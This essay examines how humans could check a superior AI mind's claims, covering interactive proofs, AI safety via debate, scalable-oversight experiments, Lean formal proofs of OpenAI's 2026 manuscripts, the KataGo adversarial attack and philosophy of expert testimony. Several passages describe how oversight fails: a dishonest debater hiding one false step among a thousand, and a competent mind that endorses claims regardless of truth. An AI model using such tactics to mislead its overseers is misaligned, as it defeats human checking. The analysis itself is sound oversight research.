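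A problem that everyone has failed to solve so far isn't necessarily hard. No one had a provably fast and always correct method for telling whether a number is composite until 2002, when Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published one. Like Lucas's method, it doesn't produce the factors. Humans therefore don't need a superior mind to tell them that a number several hundred digits long is composite, though they might need one to factorise it.

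A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, implies that the time needed to answer some questions in NP grows exponentially with the question's length. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the AI company OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had disproved this hypothesis, and released the model's output for experts to study. If the disproof is right, people can find some certificates faster than most researchers had assumed. P might still not equal NP, because the time could still grow faster than any fixed power of the question's length.

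If someone found a fast, practical method for solving every problem in NP, humans could use it to find any certificate they could check, and a superior mind would have little to add on such questions.

A negative answer is harder to certify. Suppose the mind says that three colours are not enough for a map of 50 countries. It could point out a mistake in each of the 3⁵⁰ (about 7 × 10²³) possible colourings, but a checker who looked at a billion a second would need more than 20 million years. Some maps have a short proof that three colours are not enough, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every map that needs more than three.

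### Questioning a stronger mind

A checker who can ask questions can sometimes verify an answer without a certificate. A graph is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are considered the same if renaming the dots of one gives the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots and six lines, with two lines at every dot, but no renaming turns one into the other. The difference is obvious from a drawing, but when graphs have thousands of dots, such differences can be very hard to see.

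If two graphs are the same, the renaming is a certificate. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson described a way for a powerful prover to convince a checker that two graphs are different:

1. The checker tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the graphs.
2. She renames its dots at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover tells her which graph she started from.
4. They repeat this 30 times, with a new toss and a new renaming each time.

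If the graphs are different, a sufficiently able prover will be right every time. If they are the same, what the prover sees could equally well have come from either, so it can only guess. The chance of 30 correct guesses is

(½)³⁰ = 1 ÷ 1,073,741,824,

or about one in a billion. Even an infinitely intelligent prover could do no better, because the renamed graph contains no information about the coin.

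The checker doesn't have to trust the prover, but she does have to keep the result of each coin toss secret. A mind that could hear how the coin landed, or read it from her face, would pass the test even if the graphs were the same. Her evidence is also harder to pass on than Cole's factors were. A record of 30 correct answers would not convince a stranger, who might suspect that she had told the prover what to say.

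In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that a prover can settle by answering a fast checker who tosses coins, with only a tiny chance that a lie goes undetected. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The two classes are the same, so a fast checker can use this method to check the answer to any question in PSPACE. These questions include all of NP, the "no" answers about maps, and who would win many kinds of game on a large board.

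The central trick is easiest to see in a sum. A formula has 20 variables, each of which can be 0 or 1, and the prover claims that the formula's values over all 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million, add up to N.

1. The prover sends a polynomial g(x), which is supposed to give the total when the first variable is x and the others run through all their combinations.
2. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = N.
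3. She picks a random number r from a billion possibilities and asks the prover to justify its value for g(r). This is another claim about a sum, but with 19 variables.
4. After 20 rounds there are no variables left to add over, and she works out the formula once, using the numbers she picked.

If N is wrong, the prover must send a wrong polynomial in the first round to pass step 2. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if d is 3, the chance that the wrong polynomial gives the right value at r is at most three in a billion. If it gives a wrong value, the prover must defend another false total in the next round, and so on until the checker's own calculation exposes the error. Over 20 rounds, the prover's chance of escaping detection is at most 60 in a billion.

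A mind could use this method to show that three colours are not enough for a map. The checker would need a formula that equals 1 for every correct colouring and 0 for every incorrect one, and the mind would claim that the formula's values over all possible colourings add up to 0. After a short conversation with the mind, she would be almost sure of the answer, but she would not know why the map needs a fourth colour.

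### Two minds before a weaker judge

Most questions don't come with a formula for checking the answer. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a human decides which has won.

Such a debate would help the child who could not follow a checkmate in four moves. A complete explanation had to cover 27,000 sequences of moves. In a debate, one player claims that checkmate is unavoidable, the other denies it, and they play the position out. The child only has to recognise whether the last board is checkmate. A good opponent would have chosen an escape if one existed, so the child learns something about all 27,000 sequences by looking at one.

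Irving and his colleagues proved that, if both sides play perfectly, a debate can settle any question in PSPACE before a fast judge. With a single unopposed argument, the judge can settle only questions in NP. A judge who questions one prover can also settle any question in PSPACE, but has to toss coins and turn the question into algebra. In a debate, the opponent does most of the checking by raising objections, and the judge has to assess only the small claim that the two sides end up disputing.

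The proof assumes that the honest side can find its opponent's mistakes. Beth Barnes and Christiano (2020) described how this can fail. A dishonest debater might offer a thousand-step argument with one false step, without knowing which step is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the false step. A judge who examined one step at random would find nothing wrong 999 times out of a thousand.

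In most experiments, the judge has had less information than the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked questions about stories the judge could not read. Two language models that had the story argued for different answers, using quotations that a program checked against the text. Human judges picked the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate.

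Results are less encouraging when the judge has all the information but lacks ability. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested weak language models as judges on questions that included mathematics and logic. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But they did consistently better with debate than on their own only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Humans checking a superior mind would often have the information they needed but lack the ability to answer the question themselves.

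Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often overseers succeed as the gap in ability between them and the systems they watch grows. They rated AI systems on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. Overseers rated 400 points below the system they were watching succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in a debate game, and less than 14 per cent of the time in each of three other games.

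### A proof that nobody had read

Mathematicians faced a similar problem long before language models. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough for any map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof in 1977, which went roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them.
2. It must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 patterns of countries.
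3. Each pattern can shrink to a smaller one in such a way that any four-colouring of the smaller map leads to a four-colouring of the original.
4. The smaller map has a four-colouring, because the original was the smallest map without one. So the original has one too, which is a contradiction.

Appel and Haken used a computer to check the patterns in their proof of the four-color theorem. *Limits of Truth* (Pesce, 2026), an essay on verifying the output of superior machines, notes that no human has ever surveyed the whole proof.

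In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko doubted that relying on a machine in this way gives us ordinary mathematical knowledge. He thought that a mathematician must be able to look over a proof and follow it. Here she has to believe that the machine ran correctly, which she knows from experience, as she knows the result of an experiment.

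Tymoczko imagined Martians who revered a brilliant mathematician named Simon. Simon published ordinary proofs at first, but later he began to announce that a proof was too long to write out and that he had verified it himself. The Martians came to accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that citing a computer has the same form as citing Simon, even though we have better evidence about how computers work.

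Tyler Burge replied in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that someone can know a theorem from a computer without her justification resting on experience. He held that we are entitled to accept an intelligible message from an apparently rational source unless we have a reason not to. Reading the computer's output requires eyesight, but so does reading a proof in a book, and nobody concludes from this that mathematics learned from books is experimental.

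Tymoczko and Burge disagree about whether evidence that the computer works is part of a mathematician's justification for believing a theorem it helped prove, or only answers doubts that might arise. Burge is right that mathematicians already depend on memory, books and colleagues, so relying on a computer is less of a break with the past than Tymoczko suggested. But a mathematician who wanted to verify the theorem would still need to know how likely the computer was to have gone wrong, and being entitled to rely on it, in Burge's sense, doesn't establish that.

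Mathematicians have since produced much better evidence. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas reduced the number of patterns to 633. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof in which a program checked every logical step, including the part that Appel and Haken had done by hand.

The Kepler conjecture, which says how to pack equal spheres as densely as possible, has a similar history. Thomas Hales submitted a proof in 1998. Pesce writes that twelve referees worked on it for four years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain that it was correct. Hales then led a project to put the whole proof into a form that a computer could check, and a proof-checking program accepted it in 2014.

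### Proof assistants

Gonthier and Hales used proof assistants, programs that check mathematics line by line. In Lean, now one of the most popular, a user writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small part called the kernel checks that every step follows from Lean's axioms and rules. A formal proof is therefore a certificate, much like Cole's factors.

An answer may be too long for anyone to read. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company claims to have formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry. Its AI agents turned about 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of code, or roughly 2,000 lines per page.

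Lean lets authors leave gaps in a proof, marked with the word "sorry". *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) warns that a project can compile, meaning that Lean accepts the code, while its main theorem depends on a gap elsewhere in the project. A reader therefore has to use Lean to check what the theorem depends on as well as whether the code compiles.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with claimed progress on 372 mathematical problems. The release tested on a large scale whether humans can check a reasoner that works much faster than they do. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

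Fewer than half of the results came with a formal proof. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure as 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, or about 42 per cent. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts by problem and reports formal code for 127 of the 372, or about 34 per cent.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

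Reports differ on who found the error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it. Infobae also quotes Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

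Human checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading user of Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one of those had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician tried to read a paper about one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have put it straight in the bin, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

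The formal proofs aren't easy to read either. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and measured their structure. Mathematicians state intermediate results partly to avoid proving the same thing twice. In 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs, the intermediate results made the proof longer than it would have been without them, compared with 13 per cent in Lean's main library.

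AI referees can help find mistakes, but they also miss some. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a system called OSVerify that found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after revision. In another case, an AI model repaired a faulty proof and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong with the new version, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated it. An informal review that finds no mistake is therefore much weaker evidence than a formal proof.

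None of these methods works on a proof that the checker cannot see. In late October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists was holding back the 1,147-page proof until it was convinced the proof was correct. Everyone else had only the announcement.

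### What the formal statement means

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but humans still have to decide whether that statement matches what they meant. For example, Lean's whole numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone could easily forget this and write a − b + b = a, expecting it to hold for all whole numbers, but in Lean it fails for a = 3 and b = 5.

Leaving out a condition can also change a claim. Dropping "above 10" from "some number above 10 is prime" makes the claim weaker, while dropping "above 2" from "every prime above 2 is odd" makes it false. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) describes a manuscript in OpenAI's release about a two-dimensional shape. The Lean version omits the requirement that the shape be two-dimensional, as its documentation acknowledges. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the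 formal statements matched the original problems.

Even careful people make such mistakes. A team of mathematicians translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the results. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In another seven cases, the audits found that the published theorem itself was missing an assumption, usually a trivial one. Automatic translation has the same weakness. The system in *Paper2Lean* (2026) produced projects that all compiled without gaps, but experts judged that only 473 of 494 formal items matched the original papers.

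A formal proof may also not match the written argument that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. Let

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. An AI model was given a "proof" that factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and was asked to write the argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong, because it gives −1 when x is 0 and p(0) is 1. The model returned a correct Lean proof based on the true factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean had therefore certified the theorem, but not the argument the model was given.

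Bastounis and his colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's most famous proof. In September 2026 the company announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time. One estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five, which makes it a weaker result. Bastounis and his colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean code gives humans good evidence that the theorem is true, but not that the written proof is correct.

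Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder, in general, than telling which programs halt. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a single method that always works, but people can still check a particular translation, and they may not have to read much. The main theorem of one project about random motion depends on 227 definitions and results. *LeanReviewBench* mentions a tool that selects 14 of them for humans to compare with what they meant, while the kernel checks the rest.

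A mathematician who poses a problem can often tell whether its formal version is right. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) relies on this by involving authors in formalising their own papers, since only the author knows what a statement is supposed to mean. Judging the formal version would be harder for a theorem that a superior mind had thought of, especially one involving new concepts. Pesce compares this to the story of Croesus, who asked the oracle at Delphi whether to attack Persia and was told that he would destroy a great empire if he did. He attacked and destroyed his own empire.

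People must also trust the checker, since by Löb's theorem Lean can't prove its own logic sound if that logic is consistent. Programmers can guard against mistakes in the kernel by writing a second one and running the same proof through both.

### Forecasts and moral claims

A fifty-year forecast of an ocean current has no known certificate. The superior mind could provide one for part of its reasoning by proving that the current will slow down if certain equations hold and the ocean is now in a certain state. Humans could check this proof in Lean, measure the ocean, and test the equations against past records. But no proof can show that the equations include everything that affects the current. Two superior minds could debate the forecast, which might narrow their disagreement to something humans could measure, but this would not help if both had overlooked the same influence, such as a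 volcano.

Early results give a partial check. If the mind also predicts what the current will do next year, humans can compare that prediction with what happens. A success would be evidence for the mind's model of the ocean, but the model might work for a year and fail over fifty. The mind's record on other questions might be a reason to trust it, but it isn't a check on the fifty-year forecast.

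Even waiting would not help people check the moral claim. Suppose the mind says it is wrong to break a promise merely to produce slightly more happiness. It could state its moral premises and prove that the conclusion follows from them. People who rejected the conclusion could accept the proof but reject a premise. This would show them exactly what they disagreed about, which is useful, but checking the proof in Lean could not establish who was right.

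### Whether philosophy is easier to check than to do

People often recognise a good philosophical argument that they could not have thought of. If they can do so reliably, a superior mind could do philosophy for them and they could check its work. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), an essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai on what kind of problem-solving philosophy is, gives reasons for doubt. Mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof even when they can't find one, whereas philosophers have no comparable standard.

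Dai suggested that philosophical questions may resemble the hardest classes of computational problem, whose answers are hard to check as well as to find. He also suggested that philosophical debates may never end, because someone can always produce a further argument. He compared philosophy to a type of machine, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can revise its output any number of times. Even if the machine has already printed its final answer, an observer can't be sure that it won't change it.

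If Dai is right, debate before a weaker judge will be less useful in philosophy than in chess, because the chess debate ends with a board the child can assess. A philosophical debate might never reach a point that the judge can assess, so its result could depend on when the judge stopped listening.

Paul Christiano argued in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that evaluating research is usually much easier than producing it. John Wentworth disagreed in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation in General* (2022). He pointed out that people get this impression from NP, a class that contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Writing a program that halts is trivial, for example, but no method can tell for every program whether it halts. It is unclear whether philosophy is more like factorising, where multiplying the factors checks the answer, or more like deciding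 whether somebody else's program halts.

Some philosophical arguments, like the factors of a large number, are hard to find but easy to check. Many philosophers thought that knowledge was justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in a three-page paper in 1963. A case from Bertrand Russell works in the same way. A woman looks at a clock that has always been reliable and correctly concludes that it is three o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, yet she doesn't seem to know the time. A reader can see this in a minute, even though very able people had missed the point.

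Such a counterexample is not quite a certificate, because it relies on people's judgement about the case, which could differ. A small survey in 2001 suggested that people from different cultures judge Gettier's cases differently. Édouard Machery and colleagues, in *Gettier Across Cultures* (2017), found much more agreement among people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. Agreement doesn't prove that the shared judgement is right, but it makes the counterexample harder to dismiss as one philosopher's opinion.

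Positive arguments are harder to check. The logician Bertrand Russell recalled suddenly becoming convinced, in 1894, that the ontological argument, a short argument for God's existence, was sound. He later rejected it, and remarked that it is easier to feel sure that it contains a mistake than to say exactly what the mistake is. Longer arguments from a superior mind, on subjects where humans have less practice, would presumably be harder to judge.

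Humans could probably check a superior mind's objections to their theories more easily than its own theory. If it offered them a definition of knowledge, they could test the definition on every case they could think of, but Gettier's readers had also thought of many cases and missed his. They would do better to ask an equally able second mind to look for a counterexample. Humans could then judge any case it found, but if it found none, they would not know whether one existed.

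## What humans should believe when they cannot check

Humans would be unable to check some of a superior mind's conclusions by multiplying numbers, running a proof through Lean or comparing them with a known result. They would then have to decide how much weight to give the mind's opinion alone. A version of this problem arises even if no such mind exists, because anyone can imagine a better thinker who disagrees with them.

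### An angel who might disagree

Marin Mersenne, the French friar behind most of the second set of objections to Descartes's *Meditations*, pointed out that people are often wrong about things that seem to them as bright as sunlight. He suggested that human nature may always be deceived. Descartes replied that if a conviction is so firm that we could never have a reason to doubt it, we have everything we could reasonably want (*Objections to the Meditations and Descartes's Replies*, translated by Jonathan Bennett, 2006). Somebody might claim that what we are convinced of appears false to God or an angel, and so is false "absolutely speaking". Descartes asked why we should care, since we don't believe in this absolute falsity or even suspect it.

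He thought that few beliefs are this firm. His examples were "while I think, I exist" and "what has been done can't be undone". We can't doubt these without thinking of them, and we can't think of them without believing them, so we can never doubt them. Beliefs based on the senses are not this firm, because a man with jaundice sees snow as yellow as vividly as others see it as white.

Descartes seems to admit that the angel could be right, though interpreters disagree about whether he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he deliberately left truth out of his conditions for perfect knowledge. If truth were a separate condition, only God or an angel could tell whether a belief met it, and Descartes wanted conditions that a thinker could check for herself. He showed his concern for truth by demanding extremely good reasons.

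Thomas Lennon objected that a pill could make people equally unable to doubt their beliefs, but would not have satisfied Descartes. The encyclopedia's answer is that Descartes wanted the inability to come from insight, as when we see a contradiction in denying something. If a pill produced the insight too, he would have no reason to refuse it. But a pill might produce only the feeling of insight, and whoever took it would not know the difference.

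Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1970 that Descartes was trying to show only that reason, properly used, never gives us grounds to distrust it. Truth would then consist in our beliefs fitting together, and an angel's opinion would be irrelevant. But Descartes had written to Mersenne that truth is the conformity of thought with its object. Frankfurt withdrew his claim about truth in 1978.

In *Truth and Stability in Descartes's Meditations*, Bennett (1990) gave a better explanation of why Descartes sounds so unconcerned. Bennett argued that Descartes wanted both true beliefs and stable beliefs that he would never have to give up, but didn't clearly separate the two. Being unable to doubt a belief is poor evidence that it is true, but much better evidence that it will last. If stability is the aim, a silent angel is harmless, because an error that nobody can discover will never force anyone to change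 their mind.

Others think Descartes could rule out the angel's disagreement. Mawson argues in *Eternal Truths and Cartesian Circularity* that only an all-powerful being could make our clearest perceptions false, and that such a being would be perfect and so would not deceive us. His defence relies on Descartes's view that God created even the truths of mathematics and made human minds to match them, and he acknowledges that most philosophers think this view could not be true. Tweyman (2022), in *Certainty in Descartes’ Philosophy*, limits the reply to a few truths such as "while I think, I exist". Arithmetic is not among them, so on his reading an angel who denied that two and three make five would be a real worry until we knew that God is not a deceiver.

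Descartes's reply is more useful as advice than as proof. If people have no reason to doubt a belief, imagining an angel who thinks it false does not give them one. But the reply does not show that the belief is true, and Descartes did not mean it to apply to a real angel who explains what is wrong with the belief.

### Critics who do not exist

Most beliefs are much easier to doubt than "while I think, I exist", so an imaginary critic might seem to threaten them more. Many philosophers accept conciliationism, the view that people should become less confident, or suspend judgement, when they learn that somebody about as likely to be right disagrees with them. Thomas Kelly objected in 2005 that whether any such person exists may be an accident, and that it would be odd for an accident to affect what we ought to believe.

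Barnett and Li illustrate the problem in *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement* by imagining a tyrant who can see the future. He executes 1,000 people because they would have come to believe a certain claim. The 1,000 survivors all reject the claim, but if they know what the tyrant did, their agreement should not reassure them. The disagreement he prevented seems to matter here. But possible disagreement can't always matter, because for almost anything we believe, somebody equally able could have believed the opposite.

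Their solution depends on how we select the opinions. Suppose a warehouse is full of coins with a claim on one side and its denial on the other. Each coin is biased towards landing true side up and has been tossed once. The hundred coins nearest the door are good evidence about the claim, but a list of a hundred coins that landed on the denial is worthless if a friend searched for exactly those. Imagining a critic and assigning them the opposite opinion is the same kind of selection. In the case of the tyrant, the survivors are the biased sample, and including his victims' opinions corrects the bias.

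The same applies to real people. If a million students sit a test and each gets 90 per cent of the answers right, a teacher could easily find 100 who disagree with any given correct answer.

An imaginary superior mind that disagrees with us is also a critic we chose because it disagrees, however clever we imagine it to be. Suppose a woman is 80 per cent sure that a claim is true, and she imagines a mind that is never wrong. She should think there is a 20 per cent chance that the mind would disagree with her. That is the same doubt she already had, so she should not count it again.

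People can have evidence about what a superior mind would think even if they have never met one. For example, if stronger chess players reject a certain opening more often, a fan of the opening has some reason to expect that an even stronger player would reject it too.

Nathan Ballantyne argued that philosophers are in a similar position, according to the blog Rationally Speaking (2012). He imagines critics who share a philosopher's methods and could have existed but didn't. If they had examined her best arguments, they would very likely have given her good reasons to abandon her view. A superior mind would presumably find even more. This is a fair warning about positions that only a few people have examined. But other philosophers who never existed might have answered the critics, and a superior mind might find a better argument for the same view. So she should be less sure of her view,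 but the imagined critics give her little reason to believe the opposite.

*More Hope for Conciliationism* defends conciliationism, but cites several philosophers who think the view undermines itself, and one who has written its "obituary". Able philosophers reject conciliationism, so by its own standard conciliationists should apparently suspend judgement about it. Nobody needs a theory of disagreement between equals to think that a mind with a much better record than ours is worth listening to, but it is difficult to find out whether a mind has such a record.

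### Telling an expert from an impostor

Mersenne worried that Descartes's standards would make it wrong to accept Christianity, since nobody perceives its mysteries clearly. Descartes replied that what we accept can be obscure as long as our reason for accepting it is clear. A patient can sensibly take a drug without understanding how it works if she has a clear reason to trust the doctor. Similarly, humans could sensibly accept a superior mind's conclusion without understanding it, but only if they had a clear reason to think the mind was right.

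In the *Charmides*, Socrates doubts that a layman could ever have good reason to believe that someone is a doctor. To find out, someone would have to check whether what the man says about health and disease is true and whether he treats patients correctly, and only another doctor could do that. So people who know no medicine can't tell a doctor from an impostor, and in general the people who most need an expert can't recognise one.

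Socrates was too pessimistic, because patients can see whether they get better. They can't learn much from a single recovery, since most people with a cold recover whoever treats them. But if one doctor's patients survive a dangerous illness much more often than another's, and the two groups were equally ill to begin with, a person who knows no medicine can tell which doctor to prefer.

Alvin Goldman made a fuller list in *Experts* (2001). He considered a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree, and found five kinds of evidence that she might use:

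1. the arguments the experts give, and how they answer each other
2. the opinions of other experts
3. appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including degrees and other credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records.

Goldman thought a novice could learn something from how experts debate, even if she can't follow their arguments. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps changing the subject, that is some evidence for the first. He admitted that a quick, smooth manner may only be a matter of style. This evidence would be much weaker with a superior mind, which could presumably sound convincing about anything if it understood humans well enough. A debate between two such minds would be more useful, but only if the dispute came down to something humans could judge.

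The agreement of other experts counts as evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. The agreement of a thousand copies of a superior mind might add no evidence either. Partial independence can be enough, however. Barnett and Li describe coins that are each influenced by how the last one landed. The first coin is right 75 per cent of the time, but the majority of the first five is right about 91 per cent of the time. Agreement among superior minds might count in the same way if humans could establish that the minds had developed separately.

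No human would be qualified to award a superior mind its credentials. Humans could try to build a ladder, in which they appraise a mind slightly better than theirs, that mind appraises a slightly better one, and so on. But errors would accumulate. If each appraisal had a 98 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of twenty appraisals were right would be

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

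People are fairly good at spotting one another's interests. If a tobacco company pays a scientist to study smoking, everyone knows what the company is hoping for. People could still ask who built a superior mind and who would profit if it were believed, but they would find it harder to guess what the mind itself wanted, or whether it wanted anything.

Of the ways to judge an expert, checking the track record holds up best when the expert is a superior mind. Goldman pointed out that a statement only experts can assess today may become one that anybody can assess later. A novice can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but she can see whether one happens on the predicted day. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, she has good evidence that he knows something she doesn't, even if she never learns any astronomy. Humans could test a superior mind in the same way and measure how often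 its predictions come true.

### What its testimony is worth

Suppose humans think a surprising claim has a 1 per cent chance of being true. They ask a superior mind, which gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time whether a claim is true or false, and it tells them the claim is true. They should now be only 50 per cent sure of it, though many people would be 99 per cent sure.

To see why, imagine 10,000 claims like this one. About 100 of them are true, and the mind will correctly endorse 99 of those. The other 9,900 are false, and the mind will mistakenly endorse 1 per cent of those, which is also 99. So half of the claims it endorses are false. In symbols,

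P(true | endorsed) = (0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.5.

If the mind is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the answer is very different:

(0.01 × 0.999) ÷ (0.01 × 0.999 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91.

The starting probability makes just as much difference:

| Chance before asking | After a "yes" from a mind right 99% of the time | After a "yes" from a mind right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
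| 50% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% |

The arithmetic is sound, but both numbers that go into it are questionable. The starting probability comes from humans, who are the weaker reasoners. In 1850 almost any physicist would have given a tiny probability to the claim that moving clocks run slow, and would have been wrong to put much trust in that estimate. A superior mind's most valuable conclusions might be the ones that humans had wrongly thought nearly impossible. Humans could ask the mind what the starting probability should have been, but then they would be relying on it for both numbers.

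A better method is to keep a separate record of the mind's surprising claims. If humans had given each of 100 of its past claims a 1 per cent chance of being true, and 91 turned out to be true, they would have good evidence about the next similar claim. They would not have to decide whether the original 1 per cent was reasonable.

The figure for reliability has to come from claims that humans could check. Even there, they would need a lot of them. If a mind were wrong once in every thousand answers, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting 3,000 answers in a row right:

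0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Humans would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row before they could be fairly confident that the mind was right at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

Humans who trust a superior mind on claims they can't check, because it has been right about claims they can, are assuming that it is equally reliable about both. One reason to doubt this is that a mind can usually learn from its mistakes when humans can check its answers, as a weather forecaster improves by seeing the next day's weather. Nobody gets this kind of feedback about the distant future or ethics, so a mind might be excellent at everything humans can test and still have uncorrected errors in these subjects.

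### The Go programs that lost to a simple trick

The board game Go has a real example of a record that didn't carry over. By 2022 the program KataGo was much stronger than any human player. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues then trained another program to look for its weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released that year, they reported that their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

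The attacking program did not play Go especially well. Its best method was to get KataGo to build a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save the ring. The trick was simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, used it in 2023 to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

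Programmers have since tried to fix the problem. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues, tested three defences. The first trained the program on positions people had constructed to show the weakness, the second trained it against a succession of new attackers, and the third used a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none stopped attackers that had trained against the improved program. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same trick with rings.

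KataGo's earlier record accurately showed that it beat nearly everyone in ordinary games. But those games rarely contained the positions it misjudged, so the record was a poor guide to how it would do against an opponent who looked for them. A superior mind might likewise be wrong about only one question in 100,000. If someone deliberately asked it that question, its high average accuracy would be no reason to trust the answer.

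The KataGo case is also mildly encouraging, because it shows that people can find serious mistakes in a player far better than they are. They could do this because every game of Go ends with a score. If KataGo had been giving opinions on ethics, the attackers would have had no score to show them whether they had found a mistake.

### Knowing and telling

So far we have considered only the danger that the mind might be mistaken. It might also know the truth and say something else. Competence and honesty are separate, and increasing one does not increase the other.

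Mersenne suggested that God might deceive people wisely and for their own good, as a doctor deceives the sick or a father his children. If God showed us the pure truth, he asked, who could endure it? Descartes denied that God could deceive anyone out of malice, or let our clearest judgements be false. But he did not object to theologians who thought that God speaks untruths through the prophets, like a physician who deceives patients to cure them. So on Descartes's account, even a perfectly good and all-knowing being might tell people things that aren't true.

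It is easy to see how much this matters in the earlier calculation. Suppose the mind is never mistaken, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it wants humans to believe the surprising claim and would endorse it whether or not it was true. Otherwise it is honest. If the claim started with a 1 per cent chance, then after the endorsement it has a chance of

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17.

A perfectly competent mind that may be lying raised the probability of the claim to only 17 per cent, whereas an honest mind that is right 99 per cent of the time raised it to 50 per cent. Making the first mind cleverer would not help, because the remaining doubt is about its honesty.

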